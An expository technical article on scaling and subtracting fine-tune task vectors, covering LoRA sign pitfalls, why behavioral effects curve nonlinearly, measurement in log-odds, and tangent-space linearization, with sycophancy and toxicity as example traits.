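# Scaling and Subtracting Behavioral Fine-Tunes: How Linear the Effect Is and Whether Negation Removes a Trait

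## What it means to scale or subtract a fine-tune

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a modest set of examples chosen to change its behavior. It changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but not its architecture. Anyone who has the weights from before and after a fine-tune can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones, multiply the difference by a half or by minus one, and add the result back to a model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) gave this practice its usual name and notation.

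Scaling and subtracting fine-tunes is appealing for traits, meaning tendencies that show across many prompts, such as toxicity or extraversion. If a fine-tune gives a model a trait, it seems like scaling the fine-tune should adjust the trait's strength and subtracting it should remove the trait. Many developers would like to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or give in to a user against the evidence. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer because the user objected, or calls a weak essay excellent because the user wrote it.

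### The line through two models

Write θ₀ for the weights of the starting model, the model as it stood before the fine-tune in question. It may be a raw pre-trained model or a finished chat model. Write θ₁ for the weights after the fine-tune. The task vector is the difference between them, number by number: τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Multiplying it by a scaling coefficient α before adding it gives a whole family of models:

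θ(α) = θ₀ + ατ

Setting α = 0 gives the starting model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, its entry in τ is 0.06. The weight is then 0.23 at α = 0.5, 0.32 at α = 2, and 0.14 at α = −1.

Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the starting model and the fine-tuned model. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the fine-tuned model, and negative values, which correspond to negation, extrapolate beyond the starting model in the opposite direction. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, describes α above 1 as amplifying a capability and α between 0 and 1 as attenuating it. People hope for these effects, but the formula determines only the model's weights. Training moved the weights from θ₀ to θ₁ and did not test how a model at α = 3 or α = −1 would behave.

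Trying many values of α requires no extra training. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about Portuguese well-drilling reports, tests α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 on the same test set. The arithmetic combines weights position by position, so both models must share an architecture. Song and Zheng add that both should also descend from the same pre-trained checkpoint, because otherwise weights at the same position may have unrelated functions. Since any change to the weights can damage other abilities, Ilharco and colleagues also measure performance on control tasks, which the edit is meant to leave unchanged.

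### Three operations that people call removal

**Undoing** a fine-tune means subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model that contains it. Since θ₁ − τ = θ₀ by definition, we know without an experiment that this restores the starting model's weights, apart from rounding, and its original level of the trait.

Subtracting τ no longer restores the starting model once training continues. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to flatter users and then trains it on medical questions, which adds a further change δ. The weights are now θ₀ + τ + δ, and subtracting τ leaves θ₀ + δ. This also differs from the model that medical training would have produced from θ₀, because the optimizer computed every step of δ on a network that already contained τ. If the medical examples included many blunt corrections, δ may have already cancelled half of τ, and subtracting all of τ would then overshoot by half of τ.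 Medical training may also have built on internal features that τ introduced, in which case the subtraction damages some of the medical skill. Subtracting τ + δ would still restore θ₀ exactly, but it would also remove everything the model learned from the medical training.

Subtracting τ from the starting model at full strength gives θ₀ − τ, the mirror image of the fine-tuned model around θ₀. The aim is to reduce the trait below its original level, as happened with toxicity when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxic fine-tune from GPT-2, an early language model. The algebra doesn't determine what the mirror image of a behavior is. For sycophancy, there are at least two possibilities. The model might stick to the evidence when a user objects, or it might contradict users who are right.

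**Removal by proxy.** Often nobody can isolate the training that produced a trait. A chat model may have become sycophantic during the same training that taught it to follow instructions, so subtracting all of that training would also remove the instruction-following. An engineer can instead train a new fine-tune that strengthens the trait, compute its task vector, and subtract that vector from the model she wants to repair.

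Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, subtracted a toxic fine-tune from Alpaca-LoRA, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. They trained the model further on 26,792 pairs of instructions and toxic replies, then subtracted the resulting parameter change, scaled by 0.4, from the original model. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic replies fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, helpfulness as graded by GPT-4 fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. When told to insult someone on the internet, the original model produced an insult and the edited one declined. The refusal surprised Zhang and colleagues, who knew of nothing similar in the instruction-tuning data.

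The toxic vector was trained from Alpaca-LoRA, the same model it was then subtracted from, so the arithmetic is the same as moving past the starting model in the direction opposite to the fine-tune. But the vector came from a synthetic dataset, while Alpaca-LoRA's own toxicity came from its earlier training, so the two may not match. The drop in toxic replies from 20% to 6% is good evidence that subtraction suppresses them. It is weaker evidence that the vector matched their source, because a newly induced habit of refusing would also lower that number. Only experiments can settle whether subtraction suppresses toxic replies, whether the vector matches their source, and how far past the starting model a trait will move.

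### Adapters, and how a minus sign can vanish

A full task vector is as large as the model, so most people who fine-tune large models store something smaller. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, ΔW = BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536. Training normally starts with B at zero and A random, so the adapter initially changes nothing.

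For most purposes, ΔW is the task vector for that matrix, and W₀ + αΔW is the same line as before. But the adapter file stores B and A separately, not their product, so multiplying every stored number by α scales the update by α², because (αB)(αA) = α²BA. Flipping the sign of every stored number therefore leaves the update unchanged, since (−B)(−A) = BA. Multiplying the stored numbers by 0.5 gives a quarter of the original update, multiplying by 2 gives four times the update, and multiplying by −0.5 gives a quarter of it with its original sign.

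Zhang and colleagues therefore define negation for LoRA as flipping the sign of B and leaving A unchanged. They compared this with the mistaken version, which flips both. Plain GPT-2 produced toxic text in 5.8% of samples, and a toxic adapter raised that to 34.3%. Flipping only B reduced it to 0.1%, while flipping both left it at 34.3% because the two sign changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied. Later work has kept the definition; *LoRAGuard* (2025), on watermarking adapters, allows flipping the sign of either factor as long as the other is unchanged.

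A second comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that flipping the sign of a fine-tune's parameters can badly damage the model. (IA)³, another kind of small add-on, multiplies some of a network's internal signals by learned factors. A factor of 1 leaves a signal unchanged, so the opposite of a factor l is 2 − l, not −l. Negating l directly raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.44 to about 844 at full strength and to 3 billion at a coefficient of 0.1. The model produced no toxic output at 0.1, but a model that can no longer write English can't write insults either. This is the clearest reason to measure a control task alongside the trait.

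Software has not made the trap disappear. The adapters library, according to AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, combines LoRA adapters by default by applying each weight to both A and B. An alternative setting follows Zhang and colleagues in putting the minus sign on B only, but it still multiplies A by the absolute value of the weight. The sign then comes out right and the size does not: a weight of −0.5 yields −0.25BA. When the user combines two adapters with weights 1 and −1, that setting computes

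(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ − B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither fine-tune. A further option in the library forms each product BA before weighting it, which avoids both problems, though it then compresses the sum back to a chosen rank. The library also normalizes weights unless told otherwise, so the number a user types need not be the α that the model gets.

The simplest safe way to scale a LoRA adapter is to put the coefficient outside the matrix product. Hugging Face's PEFT library does this with a function that temporarily multiplies the adapter's overall scale. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* notes that for LoRA, a multiplier between 0 and 1 is strictly equivalent to interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights. This equivalence fails in two cases, where setting the adapter to zero does not restore the original model. First, users can fully train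 some parts of the model alongside the adapter, such as bias terms or a classifier, and the multiplier does not affect those parts. Second, some initialization schemes listed in Hugging Face's *LoRA*, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, change the "frozen" weights before training begins. Subtracting the complete original weights from the complete final weights gives the correct task vector under any training scheme.

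### The alpha that belongs to training

LoRA has a setting that is also called alpha, and it is not the scaling coefficient. In full, the adapted matrix during training is W₀ + sBA, where s is the alpha setting divided by the rank. The user fixes s before training starts. By the account in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), people usually either hold the alpha setting at 32 or 64 or tie it to the rank, which makes s equal to 1 or 2. One variant divides by the square root of the rank instead, so an alpha setting of 16 at rank 16 means s = 1 under the original rule and s = 4 under the variant. With the post-training coefficient included, the formula becomes

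W(α) = W₀ + α · s · BA

Doubling α after training doubles the size of the same change, but doubling s before training produces a different change, because s affects the gradients and therefore which B and A the optimizer finds. Papers disagree on how much this matters. *Learning Rate Matters* cites theoretical work that treats tuning s as equivalent to tuning the learning rate, but *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that, on a small Llama model, raising the alpha setting reached lower losses than any learning rate could. One training step changes BA by BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA, and the paper attributes its result to the last term, which does not necessarily point toward lower loss. Under common optimizers, that term grows with the square of the learning rate, whereas the alpha setting multiplies all three terms equally.

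A reported scaling factor is easy to misread when it combines α and s. Hu, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, trained adapters at rank 8 with an alpha setting of 32, so s = 4, and then varied the combined factor. One of their systems, built on the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni, did best at a factor of 2, which is half the trained strength (α = 0.5) rather than an amplification. For a system built on another model, MOSS-Audio, fine-tuning had cut accuracy from 66.02% to 58.18%, and the best nonzero factor was 0.5 (α = 0.125), with 67.02%. Even after conversion, α = 1 only means "as trained", so a long, aggressive fine-tune and a brief one both have α = 1 but may instill a trait at very different strengths.

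### Four things "linear" can mean

Claims that a fine-tune "scales linearly" run together four statements, of which only one is automatic.

Scaling a fine-tune is *linear in the weights*, meaning that equal steps in α change any given weight by equal amounts. This follows from the formula θ₀ + ατ for every fine-tune and every α, so it is not evidence about behavior. Song and Zheng draw the same contrast, noting that vectors add exactly but do so inside a highly nonlinear system whose parts interact.

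Logits are the raw scores that a language model computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The effect of scaling is *linear in the logits* if, for a fixed prompt, each equal step in α changes any given logit by the same amount. This holds exactly only for special cases such as linearized models, which replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights (the set of such models is called the tangent space). For an ordinary network, how closely it holds has to be measured.

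The effect of scaling a fine-tune can be linear in the measured trait score, which is the sense that matters to someone who wants to adjust a trait predictably. Getting from logits to that score involves converting them to probabilities, sampling a reply, and grading it. *Persona Dosing* (2026), which adjusts traits by altering a model's internal activity instead of its weights, uses a typical set-up. GPT-4.1-mini grades replies to 20 questions per trait, and the score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the grader gives to each. It grades coherence separately. Plotting such a score against α gives a dose–response curve. A curve that is straight under one grader can bend under another that gives top marks less often, so a claim of linearity applies only to a particular grader. The curve can also rise and then fall. The Qwen system of Hu and colleagues shows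 this pattern, though in accuracy and not a trait score. It scores 55.38% without the adapter, 61.05% at half strength, and 58.93% at full strength, whereas a straight line would predict about 57.2% at half strength. Hu and colleagues chose the half-strength setting using the same questions they report results on, which inflates the 61.05% somewhat.

*Symmetric under a change of sign.* Subtraction works as the reverse of addition only if a step to −α lowers the trait by as much as a step to +α raises it. A straight dose–response curve through zero guarantees this, but symmetry doesn't require straightness, since a curve can flatten equally at both ends. Nor does a straight line on the positive side promise anything about the negative side. It helps to split the effect in two. With S(α) for the score,

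odd part = [S(α) − S(−α)] / 2

even part = [S(α) + S(−α)] / 2 − S(0)

The odd part of the effect changes sign when α does, while the even part stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced 5.8% toxic output at α = 0, 34.3% at α = 1 and 0.1% at α = −1, which gives an odd part of 17.1 percentage points and an even part of 11.4. Adding the vector raised toxicity by 28.5 points. Subtracting it lowered toxicity by 5.7 points, almost the most possible from a baseline of 5.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose in both directions, from 16.44 to 17.00 in one and to 16.67 in the other. The odd part is about 0.17 and the even part about 0.40, so most of this small damage came from moving the weights at all, regardless of direction.

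## Why equal steps in the weights give unequal steps in behavior

The formula θ₀ + ατ changes every weight in proportion to α, but the trait score does not change proportionally, for two reasons. First, the network's layers multiply one another's changes. Second, the measurement converts logits into rates or grades, which have a floor and a ceiling. Both effects can make adding a fine-tune look stronger than subtracting it, so they are easy to confuse.

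### Expanding the output in α

Fix a prompt and pick one number that the network computes for it, such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Write f(α) for that number when the weights are θ₀ + ατ. If the network is smooth around the starting weights, a Taylor expansion gives

f(α) = f(0) + aα + bα² + r(α)

The coefficient a is the sum, over all weights, of the change fine-tuning made to each weight times the output's initial sensitivity to that weight. The coefficient b is half the output's curvature in the direction of τ, which measures how fast those sensitivities change. The remainder r(α) collects the terms in α³ and higher. Halving α halves the first-order term, quarters the second-order term and cuts the cubic term to an eighth, so the first-order term dominates for small enough α unless a is zero. Whether α = 1 is small enough depends on how far the fine-tune moved the weights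 and how sharply the output curves in that direction.

The split into odd and even parts works for f just as it does for a trait score, and the expansion shows what each part contains:

odd part = aα + higher odd powers of α

even part = bα² + higher even powers of α

Adding the task vector changes the output by the even part plus the odd part, and subtracting it reverses the sign of only the odd part. If a sycophancy vector has an odd part of 2 and an even part of 0.5, adding it raises the margin by 2.5 and subtracting it lowers the margin by 1.5. If the even part were 3 instead, subtracting the vector would also raise the margin, by 1.

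### Two layers are enough to bend the line

Take a network with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. Both weights start at 1, and fine-tuning raises both to 1.5. Then

y = (1 + 0.5α)(1 + 0.5α)x

and for x = 1 this expands to 1 + α + 0.25α².

| α | Output y | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 2.25 | +1.25 |
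| 2 | 4 | +3 |

Adding the fine-tune raises the output by 1.25, but subtracting it lowers the output by only 0.75. Doubling α from 1 to 2 more than doubles the increase. At α = −2 the output reaches zero, and subtracting more makes it rise again. By α = −4 both weights equal −1, and the output returns to its starting value. Someone who kept subtracting to remove the last of a trait could bring it back in the same way.

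With matrices in place of single weights, the product is

(W₂ + αΔ₂)(W₁ + αΔ₁) = W₂W₁ + α(W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁) + α²Δ₂Δ₁

The last term is the second layer's change acting on the first layer's change. It appears even when the software scales each matrix correctly, so it is separate from the LoRA sign trap. Scaling only one of the two layers removes this term.

A deep network contains many such products. If ten layers each raise a signal by 5% at α = 1, together they raise it by 63%, and at α = −1 they lower it by 40%. At α = 3, each layer raises the signal by 15% and the total increase is 305%, far more than three times 63%. Attention adds products within a single layer, because it multiplies internal signals called queries by others called keys, and a fine-tune can change both. Normalization layers counteract this growth by rescaling signals to a standard size, so a real network's curve may flatten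 where the toy model's accelerates.

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, found a similar contrast in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They froze the weights, trained small modules that add a correction to the signal passing between layers, then scaled the corrections by α. With six modules spread through the network, perplexity on code was 1.71 at α = 1, 7.31 at α = 2 and 219 at α = 3. With a single module in the middle, it was 1.96, 2.72 and 5.51. They suggest that the overshoot builds up across the stacked modules, but say they lack a full explanation. The six modules also have six times as many trained parameters as the single one, so some of the difference may come from the edit's size rather than its depth.

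### The curve that measurement adds

Suppose the network is perfectly linear. A model must answer "Yes" or "No" to a question, "Yes" shows the trait, and the logit margin for "Yes" is −3 + 6α. With only two possible answers, the margin equals the log-odds of the trait, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the trait rate. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

| α | Logit margin | Trait rate |
|---|---|---|
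| −1 | −9 | 0.01% |
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 99.99% |

Each unit of α moves the margin by exactly 6, in either direction. The rate rises by about 90 points from α = 0 to α = 1 but by only about 5 from α = 1 to α = 2, and it falls by only about 5 from α = 0 to α = −1. Subtraction seems to do almost nothing because the starting rate was already near zero. The rate has an even part of 43 points and an odd part of 48. The margin's even part is zero, so the conversion from margin to rate creates all of the rate's even part. If the margin were 3α instead, the model would start at 50%, and the same conversion would give 95% at α = 1 and 5% at α = −1.

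Converting measured rates back into log-odds can change whether addition or subtraction appears to have the larger effect. In the GPT-2 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding the toxic adapter changed the toxicity rate by five times as many percentage points as subtracting it did. In log-odds, addition raised toxicity by 2.1 and subtraction lowered it by 4.1, about twice as much. The 4.1 is rough because the toxicity rate after subtraction, 0.1%, rests on very few toxic samples, but rounding alone could not bring it below 3.7.

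Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found this S-shaped curve in Llama-3.1-8B (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). They asked the model whether it would say statements typical of a given persona, such as a psychopath, and steered it by adding a vector to its internal activity. The log-odds of answering in character rose roughly linearly with the vector's strength, so the rate of in-character answers followed an S-curve. Putting examples of in-character answers in the prompt raised the starting log-odds, and with many examples the rate stayed near its ceiling at every strength. The pattern no longer held when the vector became too large. These results support the claim that a linear change in log-odds produces an S-curve in the rate. They don't show that scaling a fine-tune changes the log-odds linearly, because the experiment changed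 the model's activity and not its weights.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest logit, makes the curve even sharper. In the example above, the model answers "No" at every α below 0.5 and "Yes" at every α above it. In a longer reply, one early flip can change everything that follows. Over a set of prompts, the trait rate is the share whose margin has crossed zero, so the same network can produce different curves depending on which prompts the tester chose. If 100 prompts flip at values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate climbs in a nearly straight line from 0% to 100% over that range and stays at 0% for every negative α.

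A judge's grades are also bounded. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an edit that raised a Gemma model's power-seeking score from 1.87 to 3.50 on a scale from 0 to 4. A stronger edit could add at most 0.50, however far it moved the logits. On a psychopathy test, weight edits trained with three methods all scored 100%, so the test can't show which is strongest. A judge can also distort the middle of the scale, for instance by giving mild and moderate flattery the same grade.

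### Testing each claim on the right quantity

To test whether the network responds linearly, researchers should measure logits, or the log-odds between two fixed replies, one with the trait and one without. Because the replies are fixed, the measurement doesn't depend on sampling or grading. For one-token answers, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' logits. For longer replies, the log-odds can change slightly nonlinearly even if every logit changes linearly, because the model converts logits to probabilities separately for each token.

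Showing that users can adjust a trait predictably requires measuring the trait score with the decoding method and judge they will use, because linear logits don't guarantee a predictable score. Showing that subtraction reverses the trait requires measurements at both α and −α, preferably in log-odds and on prompts where the starting model shows the trait about half the time. If the starting model rarely shows the trait, the score has little room to fall, which can hide a large effect.

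People often support claims of linearity with a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points cluster around their best-fitting straight line. A high value doesn't show that the underlying curve is straight, because almost any steadily rising curve correlates strongly with α over a short range. In the yes-or-no example, the trait rates at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 4.7%, 18.2%, 50%, 81.8% and 95.3%. Their correlation with α is 0.99, even though the two middle steps are more than twice as large as the outer ones. The best-fitting line predicts a rate of −97% at α = −1. The toy network's output curves upward, but its correlation with α is also 0.99 between α = 0 and α = 3.

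Comparing the sizes of successive steps reveals both curves. Checking only whether the score at α = 0.5 is halfway between the scores at 0 and 1 would miss the S-curve, which passes through that midpoint. It also helps to fit the line to the scores at some values of α and use it to predict the scores at others, including negative ones.

### How far language models stay in the first-order regime

If the first-order term accounts for nearly all of a fine-tune's effect, the network acts like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the starting weights. Researchers call this kernel behavior, after the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by comparing those gradients. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested for it in RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They fine-tuned the model on 14 classification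 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, put the resulting weight change into the first-order formula, and compared the formula's accuracy with the fine-tuned model's. They also checked whether the gradients stayed roughly constant. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behavior.

That is weaker support for linear scaling than it may sound. Malladi and colleagues counted a task as linear if the first-order version recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so a task could qualify and still have large higher-order terms. They also measured accuracy, which can stay the same while logits change. The prompt mattered a great deal. On a question-sorting task where the prompt was just a colon, kernel regression reached 56% accuracy with 16 examples per class, while fine-tuning reached 80%. In their theory, a model stays near first order when it can almost do the task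 already and needs only a mild adjustment. If so, a fine-tune that strengthens an existing tendency to flatter should scale more linearly than one that installs an unfamiliar persona. The learning rate may matter too, since fine-tuning with the best-performing learning rate left the first-order regime even on a news-sorting task that the kernel could solve.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites this work among its evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. Measurements on more models also support this, with qualifications. In *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models, the largest of which was Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning moved the weights by at most about 0.25% of their overall size, and within that distance the squared error of the first-order formula was between 0.003% and 0.7%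 of the squared output. Taking square roots gives an error of roughly 0.5% to 8% of the output. For scaling, however, the error has to be small relative to the *change* in the output. If a fine-tune changes the output by 10%, an error of 8% of the output is most of the effect. Li and colleagues also started from models already trained on all the tasks in question, which makes further changes smaller.

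Other fine-tunes may change the weights more. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) gives a typical change of around 1% and describes as acceptable an expansion that includes the second-order term. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, tested language models with up to 34 billion parameters and report first-order errors of about 0.5% on in-context learning tasks and 2.4% on modular arithmetic. However, their in-context experiments change the examples in a prompt, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuned weights. In their arithmetic experiments, the curvature of the loss kept growing under ordinary gradient descent, while two training methods designed to limit curvature kept it down. The choice of training method might therefore affect how far a fine-tune can be scaled before its effect stops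 being roughly linear.

Keeping the weights close to their starting values makes a model's behavior only somewhat more linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities diverged from those of a linearized counterpart. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty cut the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%. A much stronger penalty cut it to 0.11 but lowered accuracy to 75%. On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty reduced the weights' movement almost ninefold but the divergence by only 41%, and the weakest penalty slightly increased the divergence. Evidence from image–text models is also mixed. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found in *Task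 Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that CLIP models leave the linear regime during fine-tuning, though *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the gap shrinks as the models grow.

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on scaling because they varied α itself. They edited one matrix in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and of Qwen2.5-7B, using both LoRA and ordinary weight changes, and compared the probabilities of paired replies with and without a trait. The log-odds rose about linearly for small α, then flattened. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the flattening comes from the network and not from the conversion to rates. Xu and colleagues propose that a large edit pushes activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle. Their formula fits most of the curves very well, but it has nine adjustable parameters, including separate ones for positive and negative α,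 so the good fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

They also tracked the combined probability of the two replies to measure whether the model could still answer sensibly. It peaked near α = 0 and fell in both directions, so this effect is mostly even in α and negation would not reverse it. Some of the fall may be harmless, since rewording the same answer also lowers the probability of those two replies. Because each edit changed a single matrix, changes in different layers could not multiply each other. A fine-tune that changes every layer adds those products, so its effect may stop being approximately linear at a smaller α.

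## Fine-tuning in the tangent space

If a network's output changes nonlinearly as α grows, one remedy is to use a model that is linear in its weights. In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network with its first-order expansion around its starting weights, fine-tuned that model, and subtracted the resulting task vectors. Compared with subtraction after ordinary fine-tuning, this removed more of the target task and harmed a control task about equally. Their experiments also contradicted the usual explanation of why adding and subtracting fine-tunes works.

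### The linearized model

Write ∇f(x; θ₀) for the gradient of the output on input x with respect to every weight, evaluated at the starting weights. The linearized model is

f_lin(x; θ₀ + ατ) = f(x; θ₀) + α τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

The first term is the starting model's output, and the second is the first-order term from the previous section. The linearized model is linear only in its weights. The input x still passes through every nonlinear layer, so the model can recognize far more than a linear classifier could.

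In the two-layer toy network from the previous section, the output was 1 + α + 0.25α². Its linearized version gives 1 + α, so adding the fine-tune raises the output by exactly 1 and subtracting it lowers the output by the same amount. At α = −4, the output is −3 and no longer rebounds.

Storing the gradients would be impractical because a language model has a separate one for every possible next token, each as long as the full list of weights. A Jacobian-vector product avoids storing them by computing τ·∇f directly. It carries two quantities through the layers together, each layer's output and the rate at which that output changes as the weights move along τ. In the toy network, the first layer outputs 1 with a rate of 0.5. The second layer's weight is also 1 and changes at a rate of 0.5, so by the product rule the final rate is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. Training holds θ₀ fixed, starts τ at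 zero, and adjusts τ by ordinary backpropagation to reduce the usual loss.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that a linearized model takes two to three times as long to run as the original and needs about twice the computation and memory to train. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slowdown for a large image model, whose forward pass took 364 milliseconds normally and 1,152 when linearized. Adding τ to θ₀ and running the ordinary network would avoid the slowdown, but would also bring back all the higher-order terms.

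### Ordinary fine-tuning had left the linear regime

Earlier researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so the network behaves like its first-order approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned three sizes of its image encoder, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, on eight classification tasks that included car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. They then applied the ordinary task vectors to the linearized model. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, accuracy should have barely changed.

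Single-task accuracy fell at every model size. The paper's published averages imply drops from about 93% to about 70% for ViT-B/32, and from about 96% to about 84% for ViT-L/14. The fine-tuned models' accuracy therefore depended substantially on the higher-order terms.

To test whether the arithmetic also depends on the nonlinear terms, the team added all eight task vectors to one model. The combined model averaged 71.4% across the eight tasks with the ordinary ViT-B/32 network, but only 57.1% with the same vectors in the linearized network. Combining fine-tunes therefore also relied on the nonlinear terms.

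Subtraction gave the opposite result. The same vectors, trained in the ordinary way, lowered performance on their task more when subtracted in the linearized network than in the ordinary network where they were trained. Something other than linearity had to explain both why arithmetic works in ordinary networks and why linearizing improves subtraction.

### Weight disentanglement

Their answer was weight disentanglement. Suppose there are T tasks with separate sets of inputs. The task vectors are disentangled if the combined model splits into a sum

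f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

in which each g_t is zero outside the inputs of task t, and g₀ is zero on the inputs of all T tasks. On a traffic sign, the combined model then behaves as if it contained only the traffic-sign vector. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, it behaves like the starting model.

To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compare predicted labels. On inputs from the first task, they count how often the model with both vectors disagrees with the model that has only the first vector. They do the same for the second task and add the two rates:

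ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ P[label with τₜ alone ≠ label with both vectors], for inputs x from task t

If adding the second vector changes 5% of predicted labels on the first task, and adding the first changes 10% on the second, the disentanglement error is 0.15. In tests with coefficients from −3 to 3, the error for ordinary CLIP models was low near the starting weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. For linearized models, it stayed low over a much larger area.

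Disentanglement doesn't require linearity, because the definition lets each g_t depend on α in any way. For example, a flattery vector could leave every non-flattery prompt untouched while its effect on flattery prompts grew with α². It would be perfectly disentangled, but subtracting it would increase flattery. A vector can also be linear without being disentangled, if it changes every logit in exact proportion to α on all prompts. The error measure also misses some interference because it counts changed labels and ignores changes in confidence.

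Pre-training appears to create the property. When the team fine-tuned randomly initialized ViT-B/32 networks, the networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on the individual tasks, but adding the vectors together gave 5.5%, about chance. There is some evidence that language models have the property too. In T5-Base, which the team fine-tuned on film reviews and on science questions, the error was low in a visible region around the starting weights.

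The definition fits behavioral traits awkwardly because it assumes that each task has its own inputs. Traffic signs and textures are separate sets of images, but sycophancy, politeness and factual accuracy can all show in the reply to a single prompt. A disentangled sycophancy vector would not affect replies to unrelated prompts, but the definition does not limit what else the vector may change on prompts where sycophancy appears.

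### How much more could be subtracted

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used ImageNet, a broad image-classification dataset, as the control task for negation. For each target task, they tried coefficients up to full strength and chose the one that lowered target accuracy most while keeping at least 95% of the starting ImageNet accuracy. The table gives average target accuracy over the eight tasks, so lower is better.

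| Image encoder | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearized afterwards | Tangent-space training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 24.0% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 19.2% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 7.9% |

Control accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 60.3% to 60.8% for ViT-B/32 and 71.8% to 72.5% for ViT-L/14. Just running the old vectors in the linearized network produced much of the gain. Training in the tangent space improved the result further for two of the three encoders but made it slightly worse for ViT-B/16.

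The gain comes mainly from selectivity, since ordinary subtraction can also push target accuracy very low if damage to other tasks isn't limited. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ViT-B/32 test at full strength (α = −1). Subtracting ordinary task vectors lowered target accuracy to 10.9% and left ImageNet accuracy at 44.7%. Subtracting tangent-space vectors lowered target accuracy further, to 6.3%, and left ImageNet accuracy at 57.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning does worse under the 95% rule because its greater damage to other tasks limits it to a smaller coefficient.

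Linearizing does make a model less capable. When an image classifier had been trained on ImageNet labels instead of image–text pairs, adding eight vectors gave 41.8% accuracy in the tangent space, against 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The linearized version had less interference between tasks, but it had learned each task less well before the vectors were added.

### What exact linearity gives a trait

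For a fixed prompt x, call τ·∇f(x; θ₀) the slope s(x). In a fully linearized language model, every logit is then

f(x; θ₀) + α s(x)

Doubling α doubles the change in each logit, and reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the change, so the even part is zero. This applies to the linearized output, but CLIP's final scores aren't strictly linear in α because CLIP rescales the encoder's output to a standard length before comparing it with text. The rescaling affects all classes equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

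Even though the logits are linear in α, the rate at which a trait appears still follows an S-curve. In generated text, the logits stay linear only until changing α leads to a different token, because the rest of the reply then continues from different text.

Each prompt also has its own slope, which need not be zero where the trait is absent. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing with a user start at 1 with a slope of 4 when the user is wrong, and at 3 with a slope of 2 when the user is right. The second slope is above zero because the fine-tune also taught some general agreeableness.

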